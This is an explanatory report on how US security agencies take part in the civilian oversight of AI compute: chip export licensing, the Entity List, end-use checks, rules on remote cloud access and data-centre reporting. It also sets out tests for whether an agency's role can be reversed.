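# Security agencies in the civilian oversight of AI compute, and whether their roles can be reversed

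## AI compute, the agencies that watch it, and what reversal means

AI compute means the specialised chips that companies use to train and run AI systems, and the data centres that house them. Training, in which a model learns from large amounts of data, takes more computation than any other part of development. The developer then runs many copies of the finished model for its users. Governments now oversee this hardware by licensing chip exports, monitoring data centres and the customers who rent from them, reviewing who owns the facilities, and testing the models trained there. Civilian departments are responsible for much of this work, but intelligence, defence and police bodies take part in all of it and make the decisions in some of it. Whether a state can later withdraw these bodies depends on what it gave them and on what counts as withdrawal.

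### Why governments regulate through chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes a detailed case for regulating AI through its hardware. A developer needs data, algorithms, compute and people who know how to combine them. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, and no government can recall a method once it has been published. US officials tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. But chips are physical objects, so a large cluster of them is hard to hide.

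A big training run needs thousands of chips working together, with the power supply and cooling to match, in buildings that can cover several football fields. Such a site can cost billions of dollars and needs permits before construction. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres of the largest class existed in 2023. Access is also easy to deny. Whoever holds a chip can cut a user off, and a chip that is busy with one user's work can't do another's. Denying access is easier because a few companies dominate the supply chain. When they wrote, one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it relied on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. A government with influence over either company can affect buyers all over the world.

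Compute also appeals to regulators because it can be measured. Officials can count chips, look up how fast each one works and write the result into a rule. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are individual arithmetic steps. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report training above 10²⁶ operations. It also set a threshold for hardware, at 10²⁰ operations per second combined with very fast networking. A cluster at that threshold, running at full speed, would take a million seconds, or about twelve days, to reach the training threshold. An inspector who knows what hardware is in a building can therefore estimate what its owner could train there and how long it would take.

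These numbers measure risk only loosely. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposed AI treaties, describes compute thresholds as an "initial filter" for models that deserve a closer look. More compute has tended to bring more capability, but this is an observed pattern that may not always hold. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given capability, so a fixed threshold becomes outdated.

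Detection also has gaps. An owner can put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, and a satellite image of a known site does not show which models run there. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on compute figures that companies report themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them. Software can recognise AI training from power use and network traffic with about 95 per cent accuracy in cooperative data centres, but nobody has systematically tested it against a customer who disguises the work. Meters built into the chips would help, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want governments to build the capacity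 to halt dangerous AI development. They also note that AI projects are visible today because frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, and that this could change.

The gaps affect who oversees compute. A regulator that trusts the companies' figures needs engineers and auditors, but one that suspects a hidden site, or a customer acting as a front for someone else, will want satellite images, intercepted messages and informants, which security agencies have. Sastry and colleagues listed the concentration of power among the risks of regulating through compute, and recommended that governments periodically review which technologies they control. Governments could also review which agencies exercise that control.

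### How security agencies differ from regulators

A civilian regulator applies rules to companies or sets standards for them. It usually publishes those rules, and companies can often take it to court. An intelligence agency gathers information on foreign states and other threats for a country's leaders. According to the Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, the US director of national intelligence heads the country's intelligence agencies and is the president's principal adviser on intelligence. Defence bodies prepare for and fight wars. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, is both an intelligence agency and part of the defence department.

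Police bodies investigate crimes, and their role in AI oversight is newer. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* reports that the US Justice Department set up a task force in October 2026 to organise its criminal and civil enforcement in matters involving AI, and that the Federal Bureau of Investigation has a representative on it. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) Because their missions differ, agencies use the same file differently. A regulator reads a data centre's customer list to see whether the owner has followed the rules, an intelligence officer reads it for leads on a foreign government, and a detective reads it for evidence against one of the customers.

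Security agencies and civilian bodies both keep secrets, so secrecy does not cleanly separate them. In August 2026 a senior NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part in the government's voluntary testing programme (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). On the civilian side, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of departments, chaired by the Treasury, that reviews foreign investments in American businesses. It neither confirms nor denies that it has received a case, and its files are exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

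These reviews differ in how much of their method is secret. CFIUS keeps companies' documents confidential but works under published regulations. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also known as Executive Order 14409, creates a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities, and developers see the assessments only "as appropriate". The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) pointed out to its clients that an intelligence agency makes the final determination under this order, rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

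Accountability differs too. A civilian department has to defend its decisions, largely in public, to the legislature, the courts and the press. An intelligence agency answers mainly to the head of government and the few legislators allowed to see secret material. Police fall in between, because an investigation can stay secret for years but a prosecution normally ends before a judge in open court.

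### Five levels of involvement

A security agency's role in a civilian process can take one of five levels, from a right to comment to full control. The lowest is *advice*, where the agency may speak and the civilian body may ignore it. For example, Executive Order 12981, which President Clinton signed in 1995, set up committees to settle disagreements between departments over export licences. Representatives of the Central Intelligence Agency sat on them without a vote (*Administration of Export Controls*, Federal Register, 1995).

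*Required consultation* goes further because the civilian body must ask for advice before it acts, though it can still disagree. Executive Order 14409, for example, required the Treasury to consult the NSA's director, among others, when it formed a clearinghouse for information on software vulnerabilities.

An agency with *a vote* can help outvote the department that chairs the meeting. Clinton's order gave the Defense Department a vote on the committee that decides licensing appeals by majority. An agency with *the final decision* can decide against the others' advice. The NSA director has this power over which AI models count as "covered frontier models", a label for models with advanced cyber capabilities. At the highest level, *leadership*, the agency runs the body. On 4 October 2026 President Trump chose the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to lead a new AI task force,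 the Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer among the task force's members and says it reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

The levels describe an agency's position in a body, but the body may have little power, so the level has to be read together with what is at stake in the decision. Clayton's task force coordinates federal policy and has 120 days to write a report. The Defense Department is two levels lower and has a single vote, but that vote can help block a sale of chips. The NSA director's decision is final, yet it feeds into a framework that companies join voluntarily, and the White House order states that nothing in the section creates a licensing requirement.

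The presence of an agency's people also does not show that it has authority. The director of national intelligence has a seat on CFIUS but no vote, while the Defense Department is a full member. An intelligence officer on secondment, who works at another institution while still belonging to the home agency, can spend years in a ministry without the right to sign anything. An agency can also have authority where it has no staff. Clinton's order gave the Defense Department the right to review any export licence application that reached the Commerce Department, which it could do from its own offices by sending a recommendation within 30 days. Presence is still useful because an officer in the room hears what companies have told the regulator.

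### Measures, roles and the four tests of reversal

Governments often relax a security control without changing who holds the power behind it. A measure is one use of a power, and a role is the standing right to use it. When CFIUS finds a national security risk that other laws do not cover, it can negotiate a mitigation agreement, a contract in which the company accepts security conditions so that the deal can go ahead. If the committee later releases the company from a condition, it has withdrawn a measure, but the same departments will review the next deal with the same powers. In export control, likewise, approving one shipment does not affect the right to review any other application.

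Reversal here means the withdrawal of a role. Four questions test it:

1. Has the legal authority ended?
2. Have the agency's staff left?
3. Has its access to information ended?
4. Can the civilian body do the work alone?

A yes to the first question makes a formal reversal. An effective reversal needs a yes to all four.

The first test is harder than it looks, even though laws and orders are mostly public. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts. But some of its tasks resemble those he assigned in Executive Order 14409 less than a year and a half later. An authority can also rest on more than one document. Three days after signing the 2026 order, Trump issued a memorandum directing the NSA's AI Security Center and several other bodies to work with industry on data centre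 security. A president who revoked only the order would leave the NSA with a role in AI compute.

The second test depends on whether an officer still belongs to the home agency, not on where the officer sits. The third concerns information that flows from companies and the civilian body to the security agency. Information sent the other way does not harm civilian control, because an intelligence service can warn a regulator that a buyer is a front company and leave the decision to the regulator. Outsiders will find this third test hard to apply, because they cannot check whether the NSA has stopped seeing companies' models as long as it does not name those companies.

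The fourth test is about money and skill. The US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, CAISI (which became CAISSI in autumn 2026), would be an obvious candidate to take over if the NSA gave up its part in testing. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), the centre has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. On that evidence, the civilian side would struggle to do the work even if the first three tests all came out well.

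### An invented case

Suppose a ministry must inspect large data centres but employs nobody who knows how. It adopts a rule that lets it borrow six officers from the national intelligence service. The officers count chips, check them against purchase records and compare each hall's power use with what the owner has declared. They file their findings in a database that the ministry and the service share. After three years parliament becomes uneasy, and the ministry repeals the rule.

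If no other statute lets the service into the same buildings, the first test is passed that day and the ministry has achieved a formal reversal. Four of the officers leave, but two stay to finish open cases, so the second test fails until they leave too. If those two resign from the service and take jobs at the ministry, they no longer count as the service's staff, though it is worth asking whether they have kept a right to return.

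The database is easier to overlook. The rule covered inspectors and did not mention data, so repealing it did not close the service's database account. The service still reads new filings without breaking any instruction, so the third test fails.

The fourth does too. For three years the ministry's staff booked the visits and wrote to the owners, but none of them learned to tell from a power meter whether a data hall was training a model. When a suspicious site turns up in the fourth year, the minister asks the security service for help. Its officers come back as a favour, and no rule limits where they may go or what they may copy, so in that respect the ministry is worse off than before the repeal.

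The fourth failure counts against the repeal even though the ministry had no inspectors before the officers came, because the test is meant to predict whether the role will return, and a ministry that cannot inspect will keep calling for help. If the ministry had paired each officer with a recruit of its own from the first year, it might have had six trained inspectors by the third. It could then have sent the officers home, closed the service's account and continued the inspections itself. If it had instead kept the rule and excused one data centre from inspection, it would have withdrawn a measure, and the six officers would have kept inspecting other sites.

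## Licensing the export of AI chips

An American company that wants to sell controlled AI chips abroad applies for a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports with both civilian and military uses. BIS is a civilian office, but it makes licensing decisions with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and draws on intelligence about the buyers. The regulations on this interagency review still closely follow Executive Order 12981, which President Clinton issued in 1995.

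The departments have long had votes on licensing, but a president could change that with a new order. In 2018 Congress recorded its opinion, now in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, that licensing should be consistent with the current order, but that opinion is not binding. The same law requires "appropriate" federal agencies to take part in licensing decisions, so it would be harder to exclude the Defense Department entirely.

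### One application, from filing to the President

Suppose a chipmaker needs a licence to ship 10,000 AI chips to a data centre in another country. Under *Part 750*, BIS's regulation on processing licences, the bureau has nine days from registering the application to check the paperwork and either handle the case itself or refer it to other departments. BIS is supposed to decide without referral as often as it can. But the Departments of Defense, State and Energy all have the right to review any application, so BIS can skip referral only for the types of application they have told it they don't need to see.

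The Energy Department is mainly concerned with goods that could help build nuclear weapons, and the Defense Department with national security and regional stability. The State Department considers most of the same issues, as well as terrorism, sanctions and equipment for foreign police. Each department has 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and one that misses the deadline is treated as having no objection. A department that recommends denial must give its reasons and cite the law and regulation behind them.

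When the departments disagree, the application goes to the Operating Committee. The commerce secretary appoints the committee's chair, who considers the departments' recommendations, hears the exporter if it wants to appear in person, and decides within 14 days, normally without a committee vote. The chair could approve the sale even if State, Defense and Energy all recommended denial.

Any of the departments can then appeal, within five days, to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, whose members are officials at the assistant secretary level. The committee decides by majority vote within 11 days. A department that loses has five days to appeal to the Export Administration Review Board, which consists of the cabinet secretaries and also decides by majority within 11 days. A department that loses there has five days to write to the President.

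The limits are nine days for BIS, 30 for the departments, 14 for the chair, and 5, 11, 5, 11 and 5 for the appeals. They total 90 days, which is also the overall limit for the government to either resolve an application or put it before the President, who has no deadline. In practice a case can take far longer without breaking the rule, because the clock stops while officials check the buyer, wait for a foreign government's assurances or negotiate changes with the exporter.

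Appeals also become harder to bring at higher levels. A Senate-confirmed official must sign the first appeal, and the head of the department must sign the next two. A Pentagon licensing analyst who opposes a sale therefore has to persuade a political appointee to appeal.

The order, as the Federal Register printed it, gave votes to five bodies, but the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency no longer exists. With four voters left, the Defense Department needs two allies to win an appeal. Alone, it can only slow a sale and force the President to look at it. Commerce also loses its special position on appeal, since the other three can outvote it.

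For some goods, the Operating Committee makes the first decision by majority vote instead of leaving it to its chair, who comes from the Commerce Department. *Executive Order 13020* (1996), in the Federal Register, required this for certain communication satellites and for technology used in the hottest parts of aircraft engines. In 2018 Congress provided that the committee "may" also vote on "emerging or foundational technology", according to the U.S. Code. If officials put AI chips in that category, the chair could lose the first decision and the Defense Department would gain a vote one level earlier. BIS's own description, *Operating Committee*, mentions only a decision by the chair.

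The exporter has fewer options than the departments. If BIS intends to deny the licence, it must tell the exporter within five days and give its reasons as far as national security allows. The exporter then has 20 days to respond. It can appeal a final denial within the Commerce Department, but it has little chance of taking the case to court, because the 2018 law exempts most export-control work from the general statutes on public rulemaking and judicial review.

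### What the intelligence agencies contribute

The Central Intelligence Agency and the military's Joint Chiefs of Staff each have a non-voting seat on all three bodies. Intelligence agencies influence decisions earlier, through the information they provide. *Part 750* requires BIS to review "any available intelligence information" when it judges whether the parties to a sale are reliable. A report that the buyer of the 10,000 chips in our example is a front for a foreign army could decide the application before any of the bodies meets.

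Intelligence officials have a more formal role in writing the rules. The 2018 law directs the President to rely on the director of national intelligence, among other officials, for advice on threats and for reviewing and approving the criteria for adding goods and foreign parties to the control lists. Security agencies also have a formal role in a few kinds of export. For satellite launches, the NSA must approve the exporter's plan for protecting encryption technology, which is close to a final decision on that part of the deal. *Executive Order 13026* gave the Justice Department, which includes the Federal Bureau of Investigation, a vote on encryption exports.

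*Export Controls* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, says that BIS processes applications on its own unclassified computer system but sends them to the other departments through a classified system that belongs to the Defense Department. State and Energy return their recommendations through the same system. A government that wanted to take the Defense Department out of licensing would need to build a replacement first. Otherwise, the department would keep its access to every referred file after losing its vote.

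But the auditors' main complaint was that the reviewers see too little. BIS writes reports on how risky foreign buyers are and stores them on a classified site that few people in the other departments can open. Energy officials did not always know that a report existed. Some reviewers told GAO that they had recommended denying applications just to start a formal dispute, because BIS shared more information once a dispute began. A count of the Defense Department's objections would therefore overstate how often it wants to stop a sale.

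Defense officials also identified seven licences from which they said BIS had dropped conditions after the Operating Committee had agreed to them. They found these by accident while searching old files for precedents. BIS acknowledged removing conditions from five of the seven. It said the conditions in three cases repeated promises the exporter had already made, and those in the other two concerned goods or uses that were not part of the sale. If so, the removals did little harm, but BIS had not consulted the departments that wrote the conditions. Its 2023 promise to send such disagreements to the Operating Committee would not have helped, because the committee had already settled these cases. Commerce accepted GAO's recommendation that it consult the other departments before removing conditions. The effect of a reviewer's vote therefore depends heavily on the civilian office that issues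 the licence afterwards.

### Getting on and off the Entity List

BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign companies, institutes and individuals that officials believe threaten American security or foreign policy, or may come to do so. An exporter needs a licence to send them the goods their listing covers. Another interagency group, the End-User Review Committee, decides who goes on the list and how strictly BIS treats applications to supply them. Commerce chairs the committee, and the other members are State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury.

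BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* lets the committee add a name by majority vote but requires a unanimous vote to remove one or change an entry. The version in the Code of Federal Regulations still contained this rule in August 2026.

In a hypothetical vote by a committee of four, Commerce, State and Energy want to remove a Chinese server maker from the list, and the Defense Department does not. The company stays on the list because removal takes all four votes, although three would have been enough to add it. The Defense Department can therefore keep a restriction in place by itself, even though it would need other members' votes to impose one.

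The Defense Department's veto is not final, though. Any member can appeal the result to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, where removals also need only a majority. The three departments that favored removal would win there by three votes to one. The Defense Department could then appeal to the Review Board, where it would lose again if no department changed sides, and then write to the President. The first committee has 30 days to vote and the appeals follow the time limits in Clinton's order, so the case could take 67 days to reach the White House. If only two departments wanted the removal, the appeal bodies would split evenly, and each tied vote would send the case up to the next level.

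The main effect of the unanimity rule is therefore to put the burden on whoever wants a company removed. Adding a company takes only the votes of three departments. Removing it over one objection requires a Senate-confirmed official in one of the three to sign an appeal against a colleague in another department, on behalf of a foreign firm that the government once thought dangerous. Few officials will want to do this for a minor company, so a single objection can keep it on the list indefinitely. Removals do happen, and a 2025 rule in the Federal Register announced some, but they require either unanimous agreement or a senior official willing to appeal.

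Controls are also easier to tighten than to loosen in a programme for trusted customers. BIS can name a foreign facility as a "validated end-user", which lets it receive specified goods without a separate licence for each shipment. BIS's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748* requires a unanimous vote to grant this status but only a majority to remove it.

One argument for this is that the government cannot recall chips that have reached a foreign army, but it can apologise to a company it listed by mistake and let the trade resume. But this justifies caution about the first removal vote more than a permanent advantage for whoever objects. A listing that made sense in one year may make none five years later, which is why the committee is supposed to review the list regularly. A simple remedy would be to require the same majority to remove a company as to add one.

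### AI chips in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion rule, which would have limited the advanced chips that whole countries could buy. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for the 2025 fiscal year calls the rule a "regulatory disaster" that would have alienated American allies. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update*, a law firm's summary, gave 30 September 2026, the end of the fiscal year, as the planned date for formal repeal. The rule therefore remained in the regulations for over a year while BIS did not enforce it. The Commerce Department also withdrew its latest attempt at a replacement.

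Without country limits, more depends on how officials treat each application. The administration reached agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia that let them buy advanced American chips under security conditions. Nazak Nikakhtar, who carried out the duties of the BIS under secretary in Trump's first term, praised the change, saying that confidential requirements for each case were more stringent than limits on a whole country. She may be right, but outsiders cannot check because they are not allowed to read the requirements. Confidential terms also give the reviewing departments more room to bargain than a published limit does.

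In 2025, BIS imposed controls on sales to China of Nvidia's H20, an AI chip that companies had until then been able to sell there without a licence. BIS can still license individual sales. The bureau's report contrasts the more than 2,100 licences that the Biden administration granted for companies on the Entity List with the 16 new ones that BIS granted in the last three quarters of 2025. The periods differ greatly in length, and the report is partly a political document, but the drop is too large for these factors to explain. The report gives no separate count of AI-chip licences for China or the Gulf.

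In autumn 2025 BIS extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of certain listed companies. China responded with sweeping limits on rare-earth magnets, citing the American rule as part of its justification. The rule lasted only weeks before Trump suspended it in a one-year trade truce with President Xi. The suspension did not change the End-User Review Committee's members or their votes.

A larger shift may have taken place inside the Commerce Department. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, insisted on the power to review and veto nearly every licence, according to several unnamed people quoted in *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg report published in Transport Topics. His predecessors rarely looked at individual applications. The same people said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick often demanded the final say, which a person familiar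 with the bureau's operations denied. If the account of Kessler is accurate, the formal rules now describe only part of the process. They let the Defense Department appeal against a decision, but offer it little help when the under secretary leaves an application undecided.

Exporters complain about waiting for licences. BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average. The bureau compares this with a 90-day "statutory benchmark", but the 90 days come from Clinton's order and the regulations. Congress's 2018 law set a non-binding aim of 30 days. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) reports that only 30 per cent of surveyed members thought BIS largely followed its own procedures and timelines, compared with 47 per cent for the other export-control agencies, such as the Pentagon's technology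 security office and the Energy Department. The council represents companies that want to sell to China, so it has an interest in the result, but its members had no obvious reason to favour the Pentagon.

The average processing time rose from 38 days in 2023 to 60 in 2024, before Kessler arrived, so he is not solely to blame for the delays. The average may leave out the worst cases because it excludes pending applications.

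Staffing is a more lasting problem. GAO found that the BIS licensing unit had 217 funded positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024, while applications rose by 53 per cent between 2013 and 2023. By Bloomberg's count, nearly a fifth of the unit's employees have left since 2024, including the director responsible for semiconductor licences. Congress raised the bureau's budget by 23 per cent for 2026, but most of the new money is for enforcement. Staffing affects whether the civilian side could do the work alone, because a bureau short of chip engineers will rely on the Defense Department's, whatever the voting rules are.

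A law that Trump signed in August 2025 gives Congress information about export licensing but little control over it. The law firm Akin's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* explains that BIS must now report every year to one committee in each chamber on licence applications involving companies on export-control lists, and on its checks of how buyers use the goods. The law doesn't let the committees vote on sales, and Akin notes that they could already have asked for all of this information.

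Other proposals would redistribute power within the executive branch. *H.R. 7151* (2024), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would have written the End-User Review Committee's votes into law, with one vote for each member. It would also have let the members who voted to list a company choose a different licensing policy for it by a majority vote among themselves. This would have given the Defense Department more influence over the treatment of every company it had helped to list. Export Compliance Daily's *Led by Project 2025 Contributors, BIS Resumes Certain Licenses* (2025) reports that Project 2025, a set of conservative policy proposals, instead recommended more oversight by Congress and giving the BIS under secretary "lead authority" over disputes between the departments before they went any higher. Kessler's reported veto gives him similar authority without any change to the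 rules.

### The June 2026 controls on two AI models

On 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export-control order on national security grounds covering Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the most advanced models of the American developer Anthropic. Anthropic switched off both models for all its customers, including those in the United States. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first major use of US export-control law against AI models instead of hardware.

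The government relaxed the order in stages. About two weeks later it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of "trusted" American organisations, which MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* says run and defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic prepared to reopen Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes Lutnick as saying that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 and to ensure "alignment across the US Government". The latter phrase suggests that other departments had a say, but Lutnick did not name them.

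Anthropic was already in a dispute with one of the likely candidates, the Defense Department. Mint's *We'll begin restoring access tomorrow* reports that the department cancelled a $200 million deal in January, after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". It is unclear whether this dispute influenced the June order.

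In his letter to Anthropic, Lutnick withdrew the controls and stated that the company no longer needed a licence to export the two models. The government kept the power to impose such controls, because a letter from a cabinet secretary cannot repeal a law. The commerce secretary still runs export controls under the U.S. Code, in consultation with the secretaries of state, defense and energy. The exemption from the usual rules on public comment and judicial review still applies. If officials became worried about Mythos 5 again, or about its successor, they could impose a new restriction as abruptly as they did on 12 June.

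The episode also gave the government better access to information. According to Lutnick's letter, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, to work with the government on standards and releases for these "and future models", and to report malicious activity. The company itself promised to let the government evaluate new models before release and to share what it learned about misuse. Some of these commitments may be sensible regardless of who asks for them. But they outlast the order that prompted them, and the parts of the letter that Mint quotes give no end date.

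The government also does not always need to use the power formally. In the same month, OpenAI held back the full launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request and offered it only to a small group of vetted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not object to extensive safety testing but did not like "the idea of the government picking the customers".

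## Monitoring chips, cloud customers and data centres

A licence specifies where a chip may go, but the buyer can still resell it, move it across a border or rent out its computing power to someone who could not have bought the chip. To find out what happens after the sale, the US government relies on inspections abroad, reports from data centres, checks on their customers and, more recently, signals from the chips. Civilian officials and private companies collect most of this information, and security agencies usually receive it later. A change in the law can therefore stop the collection while the agencies keep what they already have.

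### Inspections abroad

In an end-use check, BIS officials visit a foreign buyer, either before the bureau approves a licence, to see whether the buyer is genuine, or after delivery, to see whether the goods are still there. For AI chips this means comparing the serial numbers in the server racks with those on file. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates such visits as highly effective but too expensive for routine use. It also notes that BIS knows how many chips exporters have reported shipping to a customer over the years, but its ordinary rules do not require the customer to keep an inventory of what it has now.

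Inspectors can also be fooled. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, one of them an executive, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The scheme allegedly used non-working replica servers with the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers to stand in for real ones already sent to China. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that the machines actually run.

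A live video tour would be cheaper than a visit, but the owner could replace the camera feed with an AI-generated one. Avellar and Grunewald also describe a method that needs no visit. BIS would pick a serial number at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to the nearest US embassy or trade office, which would be hard if the chip were in another country. The burden on owners would be small, since data centres already replace faulty chips (about nine in every 2,000 a year, in one study of export-controlled chips). The embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a forged chip, and BIS would need a register of who owns which chip, which does not yet exist.

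The results of an end-use check inform BIS's view of the buyer, and the Defense Department and the other reviewing departments can ask for them when the buyer next appears on a licence application. Shipping records, which exporters file electronically for each shipment, are shared more widely. BIS, the Census Bureau and US Customs and Border Protection, a law-enforcement agency, can all read them. BIS does the inspecting itself, so it could stop the end-use checks without any security officer having to leave. The customs agency would keep its access to the shipping records, which do not depend on the checks.

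The weak point is BIS's funding. The Trump administration asked Congress for $450 million to fund BIS in fiscal year 2027, and Avellar and Grunewald think that even this would not be enough. They propose letting BIS accredit private auditors, paid for outside its budget, to do much of the checking. The civilian side could then have inspectors without borrowing any from the intelligence services. But the auditors would upload serial numbers, photographs and floor plans to a central BIS database, so someone would have to decide at the start which other agencies could access it.

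### Data centres approved in advance

BIS can also collect information by offering easier licensing in return. Its validated end-user programme, which opened to foreign data centres in October 2024, spares trusted customers from needing a licence for each shipment. Mondaq's *New Data Center Validated End User Program Creates Pathway* describes a demanding application that includes a review of the site's physical and computer security. The host government may also have to give assurances and help with on-site reviews, according to Capacity Media's *New rules could boost Nvidia's sales to China under strict oversight*. Once approved, a data centre must report to BIS twice a year and keep an inventory of its chips, which ordinary buyers do not have to do.

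Approval has to be unanimous, so the Defense Department takes part at the beginning, when the applicant has most to disclose. BIS collects the later reports. Withdrawing one site's approval would leave the Defense Department's role intact. Ending the programme would take a change to the regulations, and even then the department would still know how every approved site protects its buildings and networks.

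In January 2025 the AI Diffusion rule added a national version of the status the programme grants. Hughes Hubbard & Reed calculated in *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) that a company with this national status could obtain more than six times the computing power otherwise allowed to its entire country. BIS never enforced the rule and formally repealed it in November 2026. It is unclear how much of the pre-approval system remains in use.

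### Checks on the customers of cloud companies

A company that cannot buy advanced chips may be able to rent time on them. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks do, and report to the department when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The identity checks rested on an executive order Trump signed in January 2021, and the reporting requirement on Biden's Executive Order 14110. The Biden administration left office without issuing a final rule, and the revocation of Biden's order removed the basis for the reporting requirement. Avellar and Grunewald wrote that, as late as July 2026, the export regulations did not directly cover access to chips through the cloud.

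That changed on 19 November 2026, when a BIS rule on "remote access" took effect. The rule requires anyone exporting advanced chips to get a licence if they know the chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country access to more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts this limit at about 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 223 of the newer B300s. A European data centre with 5,000 H100s could therefore rent 700 of them to a Chinese company without triggering the licence requirement, but not 800. Separate sites count together if they share work over a network.

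To show that it does not know of any such customers, the seller must obtain the data centre's own checks on its customers and their owners, and be able to give these to BIS. If the data centre refuses, the law presumes that the seller knows of a violation unless the seller can resolve the doubt. The rule also covers chips already abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an operator that starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold needs a licence even if it had no such customers when the chips arrived. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that operators already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one.

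Private firms thus collect the records, and BIS sees most of them only when it asks. It automatically receives only monthly reports from certain chip suppliers. The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but exempts recipients with American headquarters or parent companies if the supplier files these reports. Under the published terms, no intelligence or defence agency receives any of these records directly, though any in a licence application go to the Defense Department with the rest of the file.

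BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's staff for coordinating security policy, had written the rule and directed it to act. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this unusual statement as a sign that the departments disagreed about whether to issue the rule at all. The council is not itself a security agency, but security agencies can reach the president through it without going through the licensing committees. The council may also have a role in extending the rule. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) notes that the commerce secretary can add countries to the list of five in consultation with either the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser.

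A court could overturn the rule, or a later administration could repeal it. BIS had previously advised companies that providing computing power was a service outside the export regulations. It had also asked Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it authority over such access, but Congress has not done so. WilmerHale therefore doubts that BIS can impose every part of the rule. BIS, however, argues that a 2023 regulation already prohibited some of this business. If a later government repeals the rule, sellers will no longer have to ask about a data centre's customers, but they will still have the files, which a prosecutor could subpoena.

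The rule also has a large gap. It covers only data centres abroad, because a chip installed in the United States has not been exported. The 2024 proposal would have required American cloud companies to check the identities of foreign customers, and nothing in the new rule replaces those checks for foreign customers who rent chips in the United States.

### The reports that stopped in January 2025

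Executive Order 14110 had given the government a more direct view of AI development in the United States. Companies training models above the order's compute threshold had to tell the government about the training, how they protected the finished model and what their safety tests had found. Anyone who acquired a large enough computing cluster had to report its location and computing power. The Commerce Department collected the reports under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. The order required the department to consult the secretaries of defense, state and energy and the director of national intelligence about which models and clusters to cover.

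In January 2024 the Biden White House announced that the department had begun to use these powers. BIS proposed that September to require the reports every quarter, but it had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The revocation ended the reporting duty under the order. Nobody had to dismantle equipment or recall staff, because an arrangement that depends on regular reports from companies stops working as soon as they no longer have to send them.

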